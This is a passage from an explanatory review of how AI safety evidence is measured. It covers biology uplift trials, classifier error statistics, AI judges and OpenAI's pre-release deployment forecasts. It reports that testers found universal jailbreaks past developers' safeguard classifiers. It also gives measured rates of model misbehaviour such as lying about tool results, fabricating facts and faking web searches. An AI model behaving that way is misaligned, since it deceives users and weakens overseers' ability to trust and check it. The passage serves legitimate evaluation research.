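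Vaccaro and colleagues also want uplift trials to have at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous effect does more harm than a false alarm. Their example of an effect worth detecting is a fivefold increase. Detecting that increase from a baseline of 6.6% takes only about 53 people per group, so the Active Site trial was easily large enough. But a developer that adopted this threshold would treat a fourfold increase as unimportant.

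### Computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with up to 13 hours for the longest problem. They worked either with access to several AI models or with only the internet.

In one part of the study, researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI on two sets of long problems, most of which involved coding. In the other, ten people without technical backgrounds answered questions from the remaining six sets, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Alternating let the researchers compare each person with themselves, which removes differences in ability between people. But the alternation was fixed rather than random, and the results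 for those six sets depend on only ten people.

Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes novices with AI as "4.16 times" more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, so novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate. That is still a large effect, and the whole interval is well above 1.

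The gains varied by test. Scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about human pathogens. On a long virology problem, the AI group scored slightly lower than the internet group (53.4% against 58.2%), but the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI added little on this problem because they had given both groups the most important scientific paper. If so, part of the benefit on other tests may have come from finding information faster.

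Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. However, the comparison favored the novices, because the experts could not use AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of these tests.

The paper reports that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting round the safeguards. This figure counts people whose written comments gave no sign of difficulty, and some of them may have had difficulty but not mentioned it. About a quarter of the participants with AI did mention a refusal.

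### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller laboratory study came before both of these. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five to use the internet alone. The task was to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. It took three days, and each person had two attempts.

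| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 (−16 to 73) |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 (−31 to 60) |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20 (−32 to 60) |

The paper gives no intervals. Those in the table use the same method as Hong and colleagues' intervals, and they show that the pilot provides little information about the size of the effect. With five people per group, only a gap of at least four successes would be significant on a one-sided test. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results partly reflect human advice.

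Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results consistent with uplift, but the results are also consistent with no uplift or with AI hindering people. They argue that such studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary so much. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video told volunteers to press red buttons that the equipment did not have. Observations like this can explain why AI helps or fails to help. A decision that depends on how much AI helps still needs an estimate of the effect, which requires more participants.

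### Why the results differ

The pilot was too small to contradict either of the other two studies. Those two measured different things, and the gap between their results is harder to attribute to chance, because a 3.5-fold increase is above 2.62, the upper limit that Hong and colleagues give for a typical laboratory task.

One difference is the endpoint. Zhang and colleagues scored answers, so help with any question could raise the result. The primary outcome in the Active Site trial required success at all three core tasks, so the hardest task limited how many people could succeed. Only 12 of the 77 people in the AI group assembled the DNA correctly. Even if everyone in the group had completed the other two tasks, at most 16% could have completed all three, which is below the 22% the trial needed for good statistical power.

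Laboratory work also depends on tacit skill, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do things. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

But tacit skill can't be the whole explanation. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for novices because it depends on tacit skill. It helped least with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was digital. Participants needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend materials, and the models often made mistakes in both. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. Better models could remove this obstacle even if people's manual skills didn't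 improve, so the null result may not hold for long.

Novices may also get less out of a model than it can offer. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI to show whether the person or the model is limiting their joint performance. Someone could give the model a purely digital task to do alone, in which case a trial with novices would understate the risk. A laboratory task still needs a person to do the physical work, unless equipment can do it.

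Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used AI more did better at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). But they did not randomly assign how much each person used it, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

### The choice of comparison group

Both larger studies compared AI with an internet from which the researchers had removed AI, including the summaries in search results. This is the right comparison for measuring how much AI adds to older tools, but it is a poor guide to whether releasing one more model would make a difference.

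Suppose that 7% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 15% with AI models that are already public, and 18% with a new model. The new model adds 11 percentage points over the internet alone, but only 3 over the public models. The 3 points are more relevant to deciding whether to release it. However, if each of five successive models adds 3 points to the one before, none of them looks important, although together they add 15. A trial with all three groups would show the new model's gain over both the internet alone and the public models.

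The comparison group can also have too few tools. Active Site let participants read online forums but not post on them, and it blocked email and messaging. A real attacker could ask a stranger for help under a pretext. Researchers could give both groups every realistic tool and withhold only AI from one. That would be closer to real life, but the help people received would vary more, and some of it might come from strangers using AI.

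Vaccaro and colleagues propose expressing the difference as an uplift ratio, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. A ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, and reporting both success rates alongside the ratio shows which. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that AI has made a new capability possible. In a small trial, the lack of successes without AI could easily be chance, since ten people could all fail even if the true success rate were as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% limit).

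### From participants to attackers

A trial cannot ethically ask people to make a weapon, so researchers substitute harmless tasks. The virus in the Active Site trial can't replicate by itself and is generally considered easier to make than influenza. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. Success would therefore not show that they could make a dangerous virus. The trial also did not measure how much AI helps with the steps it left out, and AI could help more or less with those than with the steps it tested.

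Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as the expertise, tools and time they require, then checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. They propose that results on a substitute task should account for at least a quarter of the variation in results on those similar tasks, leaving up to three quarters unexplained. The final check would be to measure uplift on the dangerous task itself, which nobody can do safely.

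Trial participants and real attackers may also differ in motivation. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the trial, and did not let them study the tasks outside their sessions. Someone planning an attack might spend months practising and learning to use the models well. That would probably raise success rates both with and without AI, so it would not necessarily increase the effect of AI. Paying participants more could imitate an attacker's determination, but Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that it might attract unusual participants or put unfair pressure on them.

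The Active Site trial ran with the classifiers off, so people using the public products might have received less help. An attacker could instead use a model with downloadable weights, whose safeguards are easier to remove, but that model might be less capable.

The results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published theirs about six months after the trial ended, and METR, where one of the senior authors works, counts four new frontier models released during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. By December 2026, developers had replaced all of these models with much stronger ones. The trial's upper limits apply to AI in mid-2025 and are weak evidence of how much a current model would help.

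One way to keep up would be to predict uplift from benchmark scores. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression of the form

$$U=\beta_1B_1+\beta_2B_2+\dots+\beta_nB_n$$

where $U$ is the uplift and each $B$ is a model's score on a benchmark. Researchers would estimate the weights $\beta$ from past trials, then apply them to new models. The idea is sensible, but it needs many comparable trials, and at present there are only a few, with different tasks and participants. The Active Site trial is itself an example of high benchmark scores failing to predict a large effect.

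### Novices or experts

These studies tested novices, but experts arguably matter more. They can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, so they may benefit from a better model long before novices do. A developer that waits for novices to succeed in trials could miss the point at which AI becomes dangerous when experts use it. Past attackers have often had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and a senior US biodefence researcher was probably behind the anthrax letters of 2001.

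The main reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose that one person in a million would kill millions of others if they could. A country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but its 200,000 biology PhDs would include only 0.2 on average. Even if every expert who tried succeeded, novices would be the greater danger if more than about 1 in 1,500 of the novices who tried succeeded. This assumes that dangerous intentions are equally common in both groups and that their attacks would do equal damage. An expert's attack might do much more damage, but some experts can already do the work without AI, so AI adds less to the danger they pose.

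People with some training who lack one or two skills may be the most worrying group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with problems. A trial that measures only whether people finish could miss the benefit to experts in the field, since many of them would finish anyway. Time taken and quality of work would be better measures.

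Experts are harder to study because there are fewer of them and their abilities vary widely, so two small random groups may differ a lot by chance. A crossover trial reduces this problem by having each person do one task with AI and a matched task without it, in random order. But researchers have to find tasks of equal difficulty, and people may carry over what they learned from AI in the first task to the second. METR adds that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and that research with dangerous uses needs closer oversight.

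### Fitting trials around releases

One lesson METR draws from the Active Site trial is that such trials take longer than the days or weeks developers often have between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running large trials about every six months, each with several models, and using benchmarks to check new models in between. This works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release and a few months of higher risk are tolerable. A developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back if a trial later shows that the model is dangerous.

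The trial was limited more by a shortage of people who could organise it than by money. Four organisers had to work on it for over a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. METR thinks that later trials could be quicker, and that adding another model to a trial costs little once participants have been recruited. Adding a model would still mean either recruiting more people or putting fewer in each group, and smaller groups lower the statistical power of every comparison.

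Better reporting would also help. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier public evaluations of AI help with harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and only one released its data. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a null result means that the effect was small or that the trial was too small to detect it.

METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the results of the Active Site trial. The trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. If a future trial finds a gain of 15 percentage points, researchers will know that it starts from a low base.

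METR nevertheless warns against relying on trials alone, because participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well and other people may later build tools that make a model more useful. It also advises developers to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones can take months to develop.

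## Classifier accuracy reports

As evidence that a safeguard works, developers often publish the error rates of its classifiers, which check messages to and from the model and block those that look harmful. These rates can establish how often the safeguard blocks ordinary users' harmless messages, and how well it catches kinds of misuse the developer already knows about. They are weaker evidence of how much real misuse it stops.

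### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose that a classifier checks every conversation with the invented assistant, which has 10 million a day, including 100 real attempts to get dangerous help. It flags 95% of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and 0.5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Each conversation then has one of four outcomes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
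| Harmful | 95 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) |
| Harmless | about 50,000 (false positives) | about 9,950,000 (true negatives) |

The classifier catches 95 attempts, misses 5 and raises about 50,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is 95 out of about 50,095, or roughly 0.2%. A person reviewing the flags would read more than 500 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

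Precision depends on how common harm is. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the prevalence (the true share of harmful conversations), then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Half of the assistant's flags would be correct only if the false-positive rate fell from 0.5% to about 0.001%, or one false flag per 105,000 harmless conversations.

Overall accuracy, the share of conversations that the classifier sorts correctly, is nearly meaningless here. The classifier scores 99.5%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.999%, because it would be wrong about only 100 conversations in 10 million.

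Many papers report F1 instead, which combines precision and sensitivity:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

The program that flags nothing has an F1 of zero, because its sensitivity is zero. But F1 depends on prevalence too. The assistant's classifier would have a precision of 99.5% and an F1 of 0.97 on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, but an F1 of 0.004 on the assistant's real traffic.

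A classifier with a precision of 0.2% can still be useful for deciding where to look next, because a flagged conversation is about 190 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. If a second classifier with the same error rates checked only the flagged conversations, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 90 of the 95 attempts and 250 of the 50,000 false alarms would remain flagged. This would raise the precision to 27%.

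Most classifiers give each conversation a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless use. A developer could reach almost any sensitivity by accepting enough false positives, so a sensitivity figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

### Estimating prevalence from flags

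Counting flags is a tempting way to measure how common misuse is. In the example, the classifier flags about 0.501% of conversations, which is 500 times the true prevalence. Anyone who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this. The flagged share $a$ consists of the harmful conversations that the classifier catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

$$a=s\pi+f(1-\pi)=f+(s-f)\pi$$

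Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi=\frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the people who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI models that grade other models.

With the exact figures, the estimate for the assistant is

$$\frac{0.500945\%-0.5\%}{95\%-0.5\%}=0.001\%$$

The estimate of 100 attempts a day is correct. But if the developer assumes a false-positive rate of 0.49% instead of 0.5%, the estimate rises to 0.0116%, or about 1,158 attempts a day, which is more than eleven times the true number. If the developer assumes 0.51%, the estimate is negative. Small errors have such a large effect because almost all the flags are false alarms, and the correction has to find the few real attempts by subtracting one large number from another.

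No practical test could measure the false-positive rate precisely enough to correct the estimate of daily attempts. If the classifier flags 50 of 10,000 conversations that people have confirmed to be harmless, the true rate could be between about 0.37% and 0.66%, so the corrected estimate could be anything from zero to about 14,000 attempts a day. To get within 50% of the right answer, the developer would need about 860 million confirmed harmless conversations, almost three months of the assistant's traffic.

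Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations works better. A sample of 5,000 would contain nine or ten real attempts on average, which implies about 95 among all of a day's flags. Dividing 95 by the sensitivity gives an estimate of 100 real attempts that day, including those the classifier missed. This estimate is imprecise because the sample contains so few real attempts, and the developer still has to know the sensitivity in real use.

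The correction works well when the behaviour is common. If 10% of conversations were harmful, the same mistake about the false-positive rate would change the estimate only from 10% to 10.01%.

### Published figures

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for classifiers that protect their products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first such system, named after the written rules about allowed and forbidden content that guide its training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, in which a classifier that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more.

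OpenAI's monitor also has two stages. A classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides whether a response breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI published sensitivity figures for this monitor, which it calls recall, in its system card for GPT-5.6. Its later card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test set built the same way and includes results from BioTIER, SecureBio's test of whether a system refuses hazardous biology requests and answers harmless ones.

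| Safeguard | Result | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai |
| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers | 0.05% of queries flagged | A month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers | One high-risk vulnerability | About 198,000 red-team attempts |
| GPT-5.6 biology monitor | 94.8% sensitivity | Difficult cases from real traffic and investigations, plus synthetic ones |
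| GPT-5.6 cybersecurity monitor | 80.6% sensitivity | The same kinds of case, for cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | Refused 82.9% of hazardous requests and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones | BioTIER |

#### The cost to users

Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% is probably the most reliable of these figures. It comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers ran on real traffic without affecting users. A flag rate includes correct flags, so it isn't exactly a false-positive rate. But when misuse is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, and the false-positive rate can be at most slightly higher than the flag rate. Establishing this limit doesn't require labeling any conversations. At 0.05%, the invented assistant would wrongly block about 5,000 conversations a day.

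The improvement over the 2025 system is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the first figure is a share of queries and the second a share of conversations. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a flag, a conversation with ten queries would have about a 0.5% chance. False alarms fell by about a third compared with the paper's own version of the older design, which had a flag rate of 0.073%. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

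The clearer gain was in the amount of computing required. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The final 2026 system adds about 3.5% as much computing as Cunningham and colleagues' reimplementation of the older design, so it is much easier to use on all traffic.

An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The classifier that uses internal activity flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others did. If one conversation in 1,000 were about advanced biology and all the false alarms fell on those, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05% would mean blocking half of them. A developer that wants to know how often its classifier wrongly blocks biologists therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate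 on biologists' requests.

#### Performance on known misuse

OpenAI's 94.8% figure is good evidence that its monitor catches most of the biological misuse that OpenAI knew to test for. The card gives no false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how many harmless requests the monitor blocks.

OpenAI also gives the sensitivity on biology prompts alone (87.7%) and on responses alone (89.7%). If the overall figure counts a conversation as caught when either check flags it, two checks that made mistakes independently would have missed 1.3% of conversations. The actual miss rate was 5.2%, four times as high, so each check seems more likely to miss a conversation that the other missed. Multiplying the error rates of separate safeguards would therefore overstate their combined effectiveness.

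In BioTIER, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the hazardous requests, about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.8%, but it refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, almost five times Sol's 1%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common each kind of request is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The harmless requests in BioTIER are about biology, so the 4.7% does not apply to ordinary traffic.

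Anthropic's red-team figures cover eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. Testers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the new system and 13 in 695,000 against the older design. The rate fell by almost three quarters, but only 14 vulnerabilities were found in total. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and all attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time.

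### From sensitivity to misuse stopped

A sensitivity of 95% on a labelled test set does not mean that the safeguard stops 95% of real misuse. The share it stops is roughly the product of three quantities:

$$c\times s_{\text{real}}\times g$$

Here $c$ is the share of misuse that passes through the classifier, $s_{\text{real}}$ is the sensitivity on those real attempts, and $g$ is the share of blocked attempts where the person doesn't get the help another way. If these are 90%, 80% and 50%, the safeguard stops 36% of misuse. The test-set figure is at best an estimate of $s_{\text{real}}$.

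#### Coverage

Some misuse is never screened by a classifier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes safeguards in February 2026, lists real-time classifiers among the protections for the company's more capable models. Anthropic exempts some users from these classifiers after vetting them. Claude Sonnet 4, which was still in wide use, had less extensive protections, although Anthropic considered it noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry. Gaps like these are one reason SecureBio considers the model's own refusals an important layer of protection.

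#### Labels and adaptation

A monitor's measured sensitivity may be too high or too low because the cases in a test set may differ from real misuse. OpenAI's set includes conversations that its investigators had already found. Misuse that nobody noticed can't be in the set, and a monitor may be worst at catching that kind, which would make the measured sensitivity too high. But OpenAI also chose difficult and borderline cases, which could make the measurement too low. OpenAI added synthetic examples to cover behaviour it had not seen in real traffic, and those reflect what it expects misuse to look like.

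People also disagree about which requests are harmful. On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, GPT-6 Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time even without the outer safeguards. On BioTIER, with safeguards, it refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Both results could be right, because the tests use different requests and OpenAI counts safe responses while BioTIER counts refusals. SecureBio had noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that non-refusals vary substantially in risk.

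Attackers also look for what the classifier misses. After Anthropic published its 2025 system, testers found two classes of attack that could get past it. For one of the intermediate designs, participants in Anthropic's paid red-teaming programme found no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort.

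OpenAI similarly reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see its decisions immediately, which ordinary attackers can't do. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks it was shown, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. No one could have used a sensitivity of 80.6% on a fixed test set to predict how quickly these testers would succeed.

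An attack that gets past a classifier may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. By contrast, OpenAI's best automated jailbreak barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With nothing blocking its responses, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added protections, but that drop shows only that OpenAI fixed that attack.

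#### Blocked users

In a classifier report, a blocked attempt counts as a success even if the user then tries again, switches to a less protected model or finds the information elsewhere.

Repeated attempts also make attackers easier to identify. OpenAI may review, restrict or ban accounts that reach set risk thresholds. Suppose the invented assistant's developer reviews any account with at least five flags in 20 conversations. An attacker who makes 20 attempts would almost certainly reach that threshold. If false alarms were independent, an ordinary user would have about a 1 in 22 million chance of reaching it. But false alarms often won't be independent. A virologist whose harmless questions trigger the classifier 30% of the time would have a 76% chance of being reviewed.

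### AI judges

An AI judge that marks responses as harmful or harmless is also a classifier, and its mistakes affect many of the attack success rates and refusal rates that developers publish. Chouldechova and colleagues call judges "often highly imperfect". Anthropic's count of vulnerabilities depends on such a judge. AI models wrote a list of criteria for each question, and a response counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's response did. A different cut-off could have changed the count.

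The prevalence correction is often more useful for judges than for safeguards, because failures in a difficult test are usually much more common than misuse in real traffic. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates on a calibration set, a sample with known correct labels. Testers then use those rates to correct the judge's results on the full test.

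Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and marks 8% of one model's responses as harmful and 6.5% of another's. The corrected rates are

$$\frac{8\%-5\%}{80\%-5\%}=4\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{6.5\%-5\%}{80\%-5\%}=2\%$$

In the raw results, the second model appears to fail about a fifth less often than the first. After the correction, it fails half as often.

The corrected rate depends on how accurately the classifier's error rates were measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 different ones (3.2%). With only three false matches, the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of new pairs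 similar, the corrected share would be 2.2% at the measured false-positive rate, 5% at the lower end of that range and negative at the upper end.

The study ran 10,000 simulations to estimate the uncertainty in its corrected results. Each simulation drew a new sample of the papers and new values for the judge's error rates, then applied the correction. The study reported the range that contained the middle 95% of results. Treating the judge's error rates as exactly known would make this interval too narrow. When failures are rare, the false-positive rate is usually the main source of uncertainty, so testers should label mostly harmless responses.

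*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a poor judge makes the correction unstable. With a sensitivity of 55% and a false-positive rate of 45%, the formula divides by 0.1, so a one-percentage-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the result. If the two rates are equal, the judge's flags contain no information about harm and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which applies the same correction to failure rates, therefore assumes that the judge does better than random guessing.

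Testers can reuse one calibration for many models only if the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. Its mistakes may differ if, for example, a new model gives longer answers or hides harmful advice better. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* makes a similar assumption when it applies the error rates from its calibration set to pairs of human comments, because that set contained no such pairs.

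An alternative is to label some responses from the model being tested and use the judge only to improve the estimate from those labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method of this kind called PPI++:

$$\text{estimated failure rate}=y+w\,(j_1-j_0)$$

Here $y$ is the failure rate people found in the labelled responses. The judge flagged a share $j_1$ of the full test and a share $j_0$ of the labelled responses, and $w$ is the weight given to the judge. Suppose people find that 5% of the labelled responses are harmful, while the judge flags 9% of the labelled responses and 8% of the full test. With $w=0.6$, the estimate is 4.4%. This method requires new labels for each model, but testers no longer have to assume that the judge makes the same mistakes on every model.

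A result of zero flags can't be corrected for missed failures if the judge's sensitivity is unknown. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported a failure rate of 0% in one batch of work by AI agents that handle transactions, although its sensitivity was only about 20%. The paper concludes that such a result can't limit the true failure rate without independent labels from people. With suitable labels, testers could apply the rule of three and divide the resulting limit by the judge's sensitivity. The paper's 20% wouldn't be enough for this calculation because it is the share of failure patterns the judge caught, not the share of individual failures, and some patterns may occur far more often than others.

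## Evidence from real use

The most direct way to estimate how often a deployed system fails is to check a random sample of its real conversations. If $k$ of $n$ sampled conversations contain a failure, the estimated rate is $k/n$. Because the inputs come from real use, the estimate doesn't depend on assumptions about how test inputs relate to real ones. It also covers the whole system, including safeguards and tools that benchmarks often leave out.

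Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers rely on AI judges to find failures and have to correct the estimated failure rate for the judges' errors. Measuring rare failures also requires very large samples. Estimating the invented assistant's rate of 1 in 2 million to within about 20% requires finding roughly 100 failures, which means checking 200 million conversations, or 20 days of traffic.

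Even a perfect sample of real use includes only people who have the system. It can't show what they would have done without it, so it can't establish how much risk the system adds. This evidence also arrives after release, when any failures it reveals have already reached users.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has tried to get a similar estimate before release, using a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. An AI judge then checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about the results of a tool. The share of responses it flags is the forecast. After release, the same judge checks real conversations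 with the new model to see whether the forecast was right.

Let $P_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the share of the current model's conversations that have reached point $x$, and $h_{\text{new}}(x)$ the probability that the new model's next response is harmful. The forecast is

$$\sum_x P_{\text{old}}(x)\,h_{\text{new}}(x)$$

The real rate after release depends on $P_{\text{new}}$ instead, because people may use the new model differently. The forecast will also be wrong if the new model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product.

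The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them were with GPT-5.4 and served to check the forecasts after its release. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those.

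The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The model was public by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have adjusted these forecasts to fit the results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing benchmark of difficult conversations, which it used in its system cards. They looked at kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the benchmark did so in 7 (54%).

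Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right and the benchmark got two. Three of the benchmark's six misses were about extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the benchmark, so the benchmark predicted no change. The simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was right. If the methods were equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

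Across all 27 cases, the simulation's advantage is smaller, with 20 correct predictions to the benchmark's 16. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the benchmark 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. Mistakes about small changes usually matter less, but a developer can't know before release which changes will be large. For that reason, 20 out of 27 is a better estimate of the simulation's accuracy than 12 out of 13.

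The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses would be about 15 or 7. Some errors were far larger. The table gives rates per 100,000 responses for six of the 20 behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
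|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the large rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which would have been a useful warning. But it forecast a sharp fall in calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

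A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Under the scoring rule OpenAI had registered, the simulation scored better than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better where rates changed a lot, with a smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

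The simulation compared more favourably with rates estimated from the benchmark, doing better for 6 of 9 kinds of content (P = 0.047). The team doesn't treat this result as confirmatory because it found and corrected a mistake in the benchmark's estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the benchmark look better; before it, the simulation had done better for 8 of the 9 kinds.

#### Where the errors came from

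To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This kept users' behaviour the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main cause was that the simulation and the product ran the model with different software, and says it has since fixed this. Only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helped.

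The real rates also change over time, and the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the product's instructions may explain part of this variation. A forecast based on several months of old conversations can therefore be wrong even if the simulation is perfect, and Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations.

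A forecast can match the measured outcome even when both are wrong about the true rate of misbehaviour, because the same judge produced both figures. If the judge misses half of a model's lies in the simulation and half in real use, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are half the true rate.

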